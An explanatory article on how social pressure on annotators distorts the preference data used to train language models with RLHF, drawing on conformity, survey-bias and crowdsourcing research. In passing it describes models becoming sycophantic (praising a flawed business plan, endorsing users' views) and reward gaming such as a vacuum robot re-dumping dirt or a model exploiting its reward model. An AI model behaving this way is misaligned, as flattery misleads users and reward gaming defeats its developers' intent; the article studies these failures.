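# Learning Values from Human Feedback Given under Social Pressure

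## How machines learn values from human feedback

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to get a machine to learn what people want from evidence they supply, instead of having programmers write the goal down. Researchers take this approach because written goals tend to come out wrong. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes him and repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. For much of what people ask of a language model, such as explaining something kindly or saying whether an essay is any good, nobody has a formula to write down.

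The best-known way to train language models on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. This method relies on what people say, which can depend on who will hear it. Someone who thinks a colleague's plan is poor may still call it promising, and a contractor may pick the response that a supervisor will approve. When such judgments become training data, the model learns what people were willing to say, which can differ from what they thought.

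An annotator is anyone whose judgments become training data, whether a paid worker or a user who clicks a thumbs-up. The annotator's report is the preference they express, as recorded in the data. Their private preference is what they would choose if no one could observe, reward or punish the answer. The social payoff of an answer is the approval, standing or pay that the annotator gains, or avoids losing, by giving it.

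### Kinds of feedback

The most direct kind of feedback is a demonstration, in which a person does the task and the machine learns from the example. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) points out that demonstrations have to be close to optimal, which people often can't manage. Judging is easier than producing, and many people who could never write a good poem can tell which of two is better. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this difference as one of the main reasons preference data work so well.

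In the standard comparison, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with no neutral midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response, while the public leaderboard Arena lets voters declare a tie. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which response was preferred. The preferred response may still be incorrect, because the annotator only has to judge it better than the other.

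Annotators also give ratings, for example by scoring a single response from 1 to 5, and users vote with the thumbs up or down beneath a chatbot's reply. Products collect comparisons too. ChatGPT has shown users two replies side by side and asked which they prefer, and image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and record which one the user picks.

AI developers still use paid annotators. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models reports that the company engages workers through data work platforms for tasks including "preference selection". Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as six weeks of weekly batches for around $500,000, under detailed instructions that buyer and vendor agree in advance. He also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected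 them. This makes social pressure on annotators hard to study, because it depends on unpublished conditions such as who sees the answers, who checks them, and what happens to an annotator who disagrees. Another open question, which Lambert traces to the researcher John Schulman, is whether the person who judges the responses should be the person who wrote the prompt. The concern is sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's view when it should correct it.

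### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general version of the idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores how well things are going, and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed in 2000, is to infer from a person's behaviour what reward they are optimising. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this beats plain imitation because a reward can guide a machine in situations that the demonstrations never covered. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate travellers' route preferences with a 360-million-parameter model, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The method assumes that the observed behaviour is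 optimal, a strong premise that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call demonstration by expert. Later variants soften this to "noisily expert", meaning that better actions are exponentially more likely. Even if the premise holds, many different rewards fit the same behaviour, so the algorithm needs another rule to choose among them.

### The three stages of RLHF

RLHF also infers a reward, but from judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the usual three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, a model that has only learned to predict text trains on curated pairs of prompts and good responses. In the second, annotators compare responses, and their comparisons train a reward model, which assigns a single score to any response to a prompt. In the third, the language model trains by reinforcement learning to produce responses that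 score well.

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set this pattern shortly before ChatGPT, used surprisingly little data. Lambert gives figures of roughly 10,000 examples for the first stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Training recipes have grown since. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and then added a stage of reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer. By 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training, and some developers train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into one. AI systems also supply some of the preference judgments, in proportions that companies do not disclose. Human comparison is therefore now only one of several training methods. It is still used where no program can check the answer, on questions of tone, tact, judgment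 and value. On those questions, people are presumably most likely to say something slightly different from what they think.

### From comparisons to scores

The step from "this one is better" to a number uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The model sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

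The function σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73.1%, and a difference of 2 gives 88.1%. The same formula is often easier to use in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B:

log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B).

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences matter, adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

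*From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that the formula was originally used to match players in games, and that it remains unclear why it should suit comparisons of text. Lambert, in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, complains that a single number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the annotator's psychology, culture and response to the question's framing. Those last three are part of the annotator's circumstances, and the score does not record them separately.

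### Reward against distance

In the third stage the language model could simply chase the highest score. Developers hold it back, because the reward model is only a proxy and a model that strays too far from its starting point will find responses that score well for bad reasons. The standard objective, with π for the model in training and π₀ for the model it started as, is

maximise: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

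Here x is a prompt, y is a response that π produces, and E is the average over such responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the old one's, and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one, even when moving further would increase the reward.

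If the model could take any distribution whatever, the best one has an exact form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as the starting point of their analysis:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

(Their β is the inverse of this one, so in their paper a larger β means harder optimisation.) Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, then at β = 0.5 the trained model produces the higher-scoring one e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other. Small differences in score can therefore become large differences in behaviour, even when the scores should not have differed.

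### A preference plus random error

Inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF both assume that a person has a fixed private preference, and that what the person does or says is that preference plus random error. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) builds a single framework for many kinds of feedback on this assumption. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) write the usual model with an extra parameter that multiplies the score difference inside the logistic function and represents how consistently people choose the better option. Standard practice fixes this parameter, and so treats every departure from the true preference as uniform noise rather than systematic bias. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of RLHF, added a second kind of error, a 10% chance that the human answers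 at random, on the grounds that people slip up at some constant rate even when the right answer is obvious.

The noise model is reasonably well justified. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* shows that if an observer knows only that a person does nearly as well as possible, within some margin, then the exponential distribution of choices is the one that assumes nothing further. The model is also convenient. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that if each report is a noisy sample of one stable preference, collecting more reports fixes the problem because the errors average out.

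But an observer often does know more than that, and economics helps show what goes wrong. In the econometric models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose what is best for them, and the "error" is the part of their payoff that they can see and the analyst can't. The logistic formula follows if that hidden part has a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, with an average of zero for every option. A social payoff is hidden in the same way, because the annotator knows that people will dislike one of the answers, but the dataset doesn't record this. Its average isn't zero for every option, though, because it is higher for the answer that people approve of.

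### Adding the pressure

The remedy on paper is to take the social payoff out of the error and give it a term of its own. Write u(A) for the annotator's private score for response A, and s(A) for the social payoff of reporting a preference for A. Then

log-odds of reporting A over B = [u(A) − u(B)] + w · [s(A) − s(B)].

The weight w is the strength of the pressure. At w = 0 the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, with the private score as the reward. As w grows, the report depends more on the answer's consequences for the annotator and less on what they think of the two responses. Random error remains, since the formula still gives a probability.

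Economists have used models of this form for decades. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, extended a logistic model of choice with a term for the desire to conform to what others do. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026) extends their model by letting the influence differ in size and sign between groups, so that one group's choices can make some people more likely to choose the same way and others less likely. In the notation above, w is negative for the people who become less likely to do so.

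*Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) defines the social term as a personal weight multiplied by the logarithm of the share of their reference group that a person expects to choose an option. It applies the model to 3,475 binary choices. If an annotator with a weight of 1 expects 80% of their peers to choose A, the term adds log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 to their log-odds of choosing A. The formula is the same whether the annotator wants to please the group or thinks the group probably knows better, so it can represent several kinds of pressure but does not distinguish them.

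The formula assumes that people have a private preference for social pressure to distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often don't, because people readily answer questions on which they hold no opinion. The formula can only approximate such a person by setting the private difference to zero, so the social term alone tilts the answer.

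### A flawed business plan

An example makes the quantities easier to hold on to. The numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a user shows a language model a business plan with a flaw in it. Response A praises the plan, and response B points out the flaw. An annotator compares the two and privately favours B by 0.5 in log-odds, so u(A) − u(B) = −0.5. If nobody could see or reward the choice, the annotator would choose A with probability σ(−0.5), or 37.8%. But praise is more comfortable to endorse, and the social pressure, w · [s(A) − s(B)], adds 1.2 to the log-odds of choosing A. The log-odds become −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7, so the data records a preference for A with probability σ(0.7), or 66.8%.

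No amount of ordinary noise could produce that. As an annotator pays less attention, the figure rises from 37.8% towards 50%, the rate of a coin toss, but never passes it. The 10% chance of a random answer used in the 2017 paper raises it only to 39.0%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) makes the same point about a different bias. It simulates people who give too little weight to the future, and their choices do not match the noisy-but-unbiased model at any level of noise.

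The Bradley-Terry model will still fit these reports well. It will score the praise 0.7 higher than the criticism, just as it would if the annotators were under no pressure and preferred the praise.

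## Kinds of social distortion and how they differ

The annotator in the business plan example might have felt pressure to choose praise because she wanted to seem kind, because her colleagues liked the plan, or because she guessed that the company paying for the data wants cheerful replies. Psychologists and economists have separate names for these effects. They differ in their audience, in whether people are aware of them, and in whether they persist when people answer in private, and these differences matter to anyone who wants to correct the data.

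### Looking good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good by prevailing standards. The psychologist Allen Edwards measured it in 1953. He asked some people to judge how desirable 140 personality statements were, and asked others which statements described themselves. The more desirable a statement was, the more people claimed it, with a correlation of about 0.87. But people may also have claimed desirable traits more often because those traits are common. In 1960 Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe got around this problem with 33 statements about things that people approve of but rarely manage, such as always being courteous to disagreeable people, or disapprove of but do anyway. Someone who gives the flattering answer to most of them is probably seeking approval.

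Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, find the term "social desirability bias" too vague about who desires the answer and why the respondent would care. They prefer "sensitivity bias", which also covers fear of fines or violence. They argue that it occurs only when the respondent has a person or organisation in mind, believes that this audience can at least roughly infer the answer, believes that the audience prefers a particular answer, and expects some bad consequence for not giving it. If an annotator is sure that nobody can trace her answers, the theory predicts no bias from fear of other people.

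People can also distort their answers to protect their own self-image. Someone who can't bear to think of himself as unkind may pick the kind answer even when no one is watching, without realising that it is false. Anonymity therefore removes only the bias that comes from concern about what others think.

### Going along with a group

Solomon Asch ran experiments on conformity and described them for general readers in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Each subject sat in a row of people who posed as subjects but worked for Asch. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, and the real subject answered near the end. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) reports that there were 123 subjects from three colleges and that the others all gave a wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. In the group, subjects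 sided with the wrong majority in 36.8% of those 12 rounds. Macmillan's *Asch’s Conformity Experiment*, from a textbook, reports that 76% gave in at least once. Still, nearly two-thirds of the answers given under pressure were correct.

The subjects may have believed the majority, or they may only have been avoiding embarrassment. Deutsch and Gerard complained in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) that most researchers had lumped such causes together as "group" influence, and they distinguished two kinds of conformity. In normative conformity, a person goes along with others to meet their expectations and so gain approval or avoid disapproval. In informational conformity, a person takes the others' answers as evidence about what is true.

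Privacy helps to distinguish normative from informational influence. Asch stressed in a 1956 monograph that subjects in the standard procedure had to answer publicly, just after a group of equals had given the wrong answer. When he let subjects hear the group but write their own answers privately, errors fell to about a third of the usual rate, which suggests that most of the conformity was normative. Errors also fell, but did not vanish, when Deutsch and Gerard had people answer by pressing a button in separate cubicles. The remainder is probably informational, because some people conclude that so many others can't all be wrong. OpenTextBC's *Influencing and Conforming* notes that informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, so the person's report is sincere even when mistaken.

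The results have held up reasonably well. Macmillan's *Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions* reports that conformity has declined somewhat in North America since the 1950s and varies somewhat between cultures, but that researchers have found a considerable amount wherever they have repeated the experiment.

*Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* offers a newer way to separate taste from influence. In its experiment, 174 German students chose between paintings and between answers to factual questions. They made their first 50 choices of each kind alone, which let the researchers predict what each student would pick without influence. Before making each of the last 10, they saw what five others had chosen. The students relied more on their own taste for paintings and more on the others' choices for facts, as we would expect if people use the group as evidence.

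Some of the students also knew that an evaluator would look at all six choices and pick one person to lose €10, and these students conformed more. The evaluator could not tell apart people who had made the same choice, so a student who joined the majority shared the risk with more people. When the evaluator handed out €10 instead, students had a reason to stand out, and conformity weakened. Some conformity that looks like a wish to belong may therefore be a sensible response to how an employer or a platform hands out rewards and penalties.

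### Hiding a preference

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification in a 1987 article and developed the idea in the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Preference falsification means knowingly expressing a preference one does not hold, under perceived social pressure, to control what others think one wants. Kuran distinguishes this from self-censorship, which is only keeping quiet. An annotator who skips an awkward comparison is censoring herself, but she would be falsifying her preference if she picked the approved answer against her own view. Voting for a second choice in a secret ballot because the favourite can't win isn't preference falsification either, since nobody sees the vote.

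In Kuran's theory, a person weighs the reputation that a public position brings against the discomfort of misrepresenting oneself. The reputation depends on how many people openly support each side, so each person's public position depends on everyone else's. In an example from 1991, Kuran describes ten people who dislike a government. One will protest regardless, two will join once 20% of the group is protesting, and the others need 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. At first, only one person protests. If one of the two who need 20% comes to need only 10%, that person joins, which brings in the next, and this small change in one person leads to a protest by nine of the ten. Annotators usually can't see each other's answers, so such sudden swings seem likelier in public votes and ratings than in paid comparisons.

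Kuran also argues that people who falsify a preference falsify what they know too, because a pretence needs reasons to be convincing. Asking annotators to explain their comparisons may therefore fail to expose the insincere ones.

People with quite different tastes can end up giving exactly the same answer. Bernheim (1994), in *A Theory of Conformity*, shows how, with a model in which people care about status, and status depends on what others infer about a person's tastes from what the person does. In a simple version, each person has a taste t between −1 and 1 and chooses a public position x. Observers think most highly of people whose taste is 0, but they can see only x. Each person's payoff is

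payoff = −(x − t)² − λ · E[t² | x].

The first term is the discomfort of taking a position that differs from one's own taste. The second is the loss of status, where E[t² | x] is the observers' estimate of the squared distance from 0 of the taste of someone who chooses x, and λ is how much status matters.

Suppose that tastes are spread evenly and everyone chooses 0. Observers then learn nothing from the choice, and their estimate of t² is the average, 1/3. They assume that anyone who chooses differently is an extremist with t² = 1, which is reasonable because extremists gain the most from doing so. With λ = 2, a person who chooses differently loses 2 × (1 − 1/3) = 4/3 in status. Even an extremist gains at most 1 in comfort, so everyone stays at 0. Bernheim finds that no such conformity emerges when status matters little.

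A dataset collected from this group would show perfect agreement but contain no information about anyone's taste. High agreement between annotators is usually a good sign, but under strong social pressure annotators may agree without sharing a preference.

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most of the others accept it. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported in 1993 that students at Princeton were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. This mistaken belief differs from a false report but can cause one, because an annotator who overestimates how many people would disapprove of an answer feels more pressure than the facts warrant. A secret ballot reveals what the members think, but they keep misjudging each other until someone publishes the result.

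### Pleasing the person who asks

Martin Orne argued in 1962 that people in psychology experiments try to be good subjects by looking for hints about what the researcher hopes to find and acting on them. Orne called these hints demand characteristics, and the resulting change in behaviour is a demand effect.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, distinguish experimenter demand effects from social desirability bias, in which people do what seems moral or admirable whether or not it suits the researcher. The two can change behavior in opposite ways. If a researcher studying how people share money seems to want proof that they are selfish, a participant who wants to help will keep more of the money and one who wants to look good will give more away. Anonymity may not remove a demand effect, because an anonymous participant can still help the study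 come out as hoped. De Quidt and colleagues leave open whether people want to please the researcher out of kindness, because they expect something in return, or because they mistakenly believe they are contributing to science.

The table compares these effects on the three points that matter most for correcting the data.

| Effect | Audience | Does the person know the report is false? | Does it disappear in private? |
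|---|---|---|---|
| Social desirability bias | Anyone who might judge the person, including the person | Sometimes; it can be self-deception | Only the part meant for other people |
| Normative conformity | The group whose approval is at stake | Usually | Mostly |
| Informational conformity | None; the group serves as evidence | No, the person believes it | No |
| Preference falsification | Whoever can reward or punish the answer | Yes, by definition | Yes |
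| Demand effect | The researcher or the buyer of the data | Often, but not always | Not if the person still wants to help |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Group members whose views the person misjudges | The false belief is about others; a report based on it may be knowingly false | The false reports do; the false belief stays |

The categories overlap. An annotator who praises a bad plan because her supervisor likes optimism is both falsifying a preference and responding to demand, and the data usually would not distinguish the two.

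### Neighbouring problems

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Blair and colleagues measure bias as the gap between what people report and what is true of them, and they point out that this makes sense only if each respondent has a true value. Their measure therefore doesn't apply to non-attitudes, because the respondent has no opinion to hide.

Pressure can also change a preference instead of hiding it. In *Rationalizing systematic discrepancies between election outcomes and opinion polls*, Gamberi, Vivo and colleagues (2022) use the psychologist Serge Moscovici's distinction between compliance, in which people adopt the group's view only in public, and conversion, in which they come to hold it. In their model, each voter has a secret vote and a declared one. Declared opinion influences other people's declarations (compliance) and their secret votes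 (conversion), and each voter also has some tendency to be consistent. Under some settings, the majority declares for one candidate and votes for the other. An analyst who sees only the declarations can't tell whether compliance or conversion is at work, and most preference datasets contain only declarations.

Researchers disagree about how common conversion is. Bernheim and Exley, in *Understanding conformity*, observe that economists mostly explain conformity with fixed tastes and changing beliefs, while other social scientists take seriously the possibility that tastes change. Kuran's theory allows for both. When one generation hides its objections to an institution, the next may never hear them and so support it sincerely.

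Sycophancy is the model's behaviour, not the annotator's. A model can become sycophantic because annotators choose praise out of politeness or because they actually enjoy flattery. In the second case, the annotators report their preferences accurately, and the problem is the preferences themselves.

### Hard cases

Suppose an annotator grew up with a rule against mocking people and still feels bound by it when she is alone. Her dislike of a cruel joke then counts as a private preference, wherever it came from, because nobody else is pressuring her. Under Blair and colleagues' theory, she might count as biased, with herself as the audience and guilt as the penalty. The two views differ on whether guilt is part of what she wants or interferes with it. Her conscience can't change the true answer to a factual question, such as whether she voted, but her preference has no separate record to check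 it against, and secrecy won't reveal a different one.

An annotator may disagree with the written guidelines she follows. Suppose they tell her to favour short answers, and she likes long ones. She knows her choices don't match her taste, makes them because someone pays for and checks her work, and would choose differently if left to herself. Whether this is preference falsification depends on what she was asked. Her choice is an honest answer if she was asked which response fits the guidelines better, but not if she was asked which one she prefers. The recorded choice is the same either way, so anyone who uses the data has to know which question she was answering. Otherwise, they might train a model on the company's policy and describe the result as what people want.

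The last case is an annotator who changes her mind after colleagues give her good arguments. She would now give the same answer in private, so her report is sincere. Most people would call this learning. But some of Asch's subjects also came to believe the majority, and they had heard no arguments, only several people giving the same wrong answer. The definitions do not distinguish good reasons for changing one's mind from bad ones. Even when the reasons are good, five annotators persuaded by the same comment do not provide five independent judgments.

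### How large the effects are in surveys

Survey researchers have long tried to measure these effects, often with list experiments, in which respondents say how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones. Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments from 92 papers, up to the end of 2017, in which the researchers had expected people to exaggerate or hide something. They compared the results with answers to direct questions. In the table below, a positive number means people reported more of the thing when asked directly.

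| Topic | Expected distortion | Average bias, in percentage points | 95% interval | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Exaggerated | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Hidden | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | Hidden | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voting in elections | Exaggerated | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Hidden | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
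| Religious prejudice | Hidden | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Hidden | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |

The biases are clearest where a wrong answer could lead to prison, and close to zero for prejudice, which surprised the researchers. They also vary a lot within a topic. For questions about support for authoritarian regimes, *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* puts the middle half of expected biases between 4.5 and 23.9 points.

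Starting from an even split, a bias of 14 points is about 0.6 in log-odds and a bias of 4 points is about 0.16. The business plan example used an invented pressure of 1.2, roughly twice what people feel, on average, when a survey asks whether they support a dictator. A more typical pressure would change the majority answer only when the private preference is already close to even.

The small numbers are only partly reassuring. List experiments are about 14 times as noisy as direct questions, and Blair and colleagues say that they can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points in most areas, but not smaller ones. List experiments also don't measure self-deception, because they hide answers only from other people. Opposite biases can cancel out too, since, as Blair and colleagues note, people may hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. Where independent records exist, the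 errors can be much larger. One review that they cite found that 30–70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it. In a 1952 American survey, 74% of respondents said they had voted, when official turnout was 63%, although Blair and colleagues attribute most errors of this kind to faulty memory rather than embarrassment.

Other reviews tend to find somewhat larger effects. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* (2019) combines 246 estimates from 54 studies and finds that people were 8.9 points more likely to select a sensitive item in a list experiment than when asked directly. Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann (2021), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, combine 303 estimates and also find that list experiments reveal more of what people hide, though results vary widely between studies. Both Ehler and colleagues and the studies they reviewed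 assume that the less flattering estimate is more accurate, which is plausible but hard to check. Blair and colleagues made a special effort to find unpublished experiments, which may explain part of the gap, though Ehler and colleagues saw no sign that publication bias had inflated their own estimate.

To measure demand effects, de Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger. They told some participants that they expected them to do more of something than usual, and told others that they expected less. The two groups differed by only 0.13 standard deviations on average. When the researchers instead said "You will do us a favor if you" do more, or less, than usual, the gap rose to 0.6 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, these gaps correspond to about 5 and 24 percentage points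 on a question that otherwise splits people evenly. In a task that required effort, pleasing the researcher was worth as much to participants as a 20% increase in performance pay.

Other studies mostly find small effects or none. Mummolo and Peterson found no evidence of demand effects in five online surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports the same for 2,254 people, who understood what the researchers expected but behaved no differently. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 results and finds an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations, but it predicts effects ranging from a large shift towards the researcher's hypothesis to a moderate shift away from it. The latest review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund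 and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design normally addresses it.

Most of these participants took part briefly and had little to lose by ignoring a hint. Annotators have more to lose. The buyer of preference data puts its wishes in writing and can stop sending work to people who disregard them. This is closer to the request for a favour than to the mild hint, so the gap of 0.6 may be a better guide for annotation than the gap of 0.13.

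## What the data show about social pressure in feedback

Researchers have run experiments on paid annotators and on people who vote on websites, mostly using questions with a right answer so they can count the mistakes that social influence causes. Other researchers have examined existing preference datasets to see whether people choose responses that agree with the user. Unlike the experiments, these datasets can't show that pressure changed an answer, because they record only the answer and people may favour agreement for other reasons.

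### Workers who see other people's answers

Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, paid workers to judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic. Experts at NIST, the American standards agency, had already judged the same documents, and workers who saw only the topic and the document agreed with them about 80% of the time. Eickhoff showed other workers a made-up number of earlier users, out of ten, who had called the document relevant. The higher the number, the more often workers answered "relevant", whether or not the document was. Low numbers made them answer "relevant" less often, though this effect was slightly weaker, and numbers from four to six made no considerable difference.

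Because invented votes are an artificial test, Eickhoff also showed workers the real votes of the people before them. Accuracy still fell, from 80% to 76%, apparently because later workers followed early ones who had got it wrong. In a larger run, with 4,500 pairs of topics and documents and three workers per pair, accuracy was 79% without the votes and 69% with them. Accuracy fell from 79% to 60% on one set of medical topics, but only from 68% to 67% on another.

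Eickhoff also used the labels to train systems that rank search results. For web pages, a neural network scored 0.30 on a standard measure of ranking quality when trained on labels from workers who had judged alone, and 0.20 when trained on labels from workers who had seen the votes. A standard formula that needs no training scored 0.24.

These workers had no contact with the earlier users, so they had little reason to fear embarrassment. They probably took the votes as evidence, which is informational conformity. But Eickhoff hired the workers for the larger run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs where the people who post the jobs can refuse to pay for poor work. Workers may also have followed the majority because they thought a very different answer would look like poor work, and the experiment can't separate this motive from the first.

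Labelling an answer as popular has a smaller effect. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to choose the better of two answers, listed in random order, to questions such as how many dots a picture contains. The 586 workers in the control group chose the top answer 52% of the time, which reflects a slight tendency to favour the first answer. Another 587 workers saw the top answer labelled as the most popular and chose it 59% of the time. The label raised the log-odds of choosing the top answer by about 0.28, roughly half the average bias that Blair and colleagues found when surveys asked about support for authoritarian regimes. The workers earned the same flat fee whether they were right or wrong, so they lost no money by following the label.

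People can follow a wrong majority even when they are paid to be right. In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) ran 60 trials, each with 20 people, on factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think that science and technology improve our lives. Participants answered alone, saw how the others had voted and answered again, and the researchers paid them according to their accuracy. In the 33 trials where the majority was initially right, the share of correct answers rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points. In the 26 where the majority was initially wrong, it fell by an average of 6.3 points. The remaining trial began evenly split.

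People who find themselves in the majority rarely switch, so most of the switching is towards the majority. People who were wrong at first changed their answers more often than people who were right (21% against 13%), but not often enough to correct the groups whose majority started out wrong. In one trial, support for the wrong answer grew from 53% to 74%, and someone who saw only the final votes would have taken that for a solid consensus. A preference comparison is also a choice between two options, so annotators who could see each other's choices would probably agree more often without being better informed.

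### Public votes as preference data

Voters on public websites see each other's choices, and AI researchers use their votes as training data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes one such dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, which contains 385,000 preferences from 18 Reddit communities. Each example pairs two comments on the same post, and the preferred comment is the one that appeared later but earned the higher score. This rule prevents a comment from winning just because people had longer to vote for it.

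*WorldPM* (2025) uses replies from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and scores each one by subtracting down-votes from up-votes. A reply gets one extra up-vote if the person who asked the question accepts it. The reply with the higher score counts as preferred, however small the difference, so a single vote can decide which reply the model learns to favour. *WorldPM* tested whether pairs with close scores made worse training data and concluded that the size of the difference didn't matter.

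A single vote can also influence the votes that follow. In a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013, *Social influence bias*) took 101,281 comments and randomly gave some an up-vote, gave others a down-vote and left the rest alone. The next person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it, and the comment's final score was 25% higher on average. Because the first vote was random, the quality of the comments can't explain these differences.

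Fake down-votes attracted more down-votes, but they also attracted up-votes from people who seemed to want to correct an unfair score. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. MIT News reports that the herding varied by topic, appearing in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or stories filed under "fun".

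The proportion of up-votes changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect of an early up-vote came from people voting differently than they otherwise would have. The researchers observed the same users many times, so they could also check whether an early up-vote attracted more generous voters, and Taylor says they found little evidence that it did. The votes don't show whether the people who voted differently also came to like the comments more.

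In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) report partly different results from an experiment on Reddit itself. They sampled 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments and gave about a third of each an up-vote and about a third a down-vote. An up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but had no clear effect on the average comment. A down-vote lowered a post's score by 5% and a comment's by 37%, so any attempts to correct unfair down-votes were too weak to cancel them.

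The difference may come from how the two sites display comments. Glenski and Weninger point out that Reddit ranks comments by score and by default shows only the top 200, while the site in the 2013 experiment ordered them by time. On Reddit, a comment with an early down-vote moves down the page and fewer people see it, which can lower its score even if earlier votes don't influence anyone's opinion. The sites may also have different cultures. When the 2013 results appeared, Duncan Watts of Microsoft Research asked whether the bias towards positive votes was specific to that site.

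How much this matters for a dataset built from votes depends on who votes first. If early votes were random, as they were in these experiments, herding would mostly add noise, which averages out over hundreds of thousands of pairs. But real early votes aren't random, and may come from a community's keenest members, who have similar tastes. Herding would then increase those members' influence. Neither experiment measured how much this shifts the resulting preferences.

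### Working for whoever pays

Workers who can't see anyone else's answers can still guess what the requester wants. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine Mechanical Turk workers about labelling hate speech and watched over a shared screen as they tagged misogynistic tweets. All nine used the platform mainly for the money, and most put the requester's instructions ahead of their own values. One explained the usual approach to hate speech: "Do I think it's always hate speech? No, but uh, you follow the rules". Workers had a practical reason to follow instructions, since a requester can reject their work and never hire them again.

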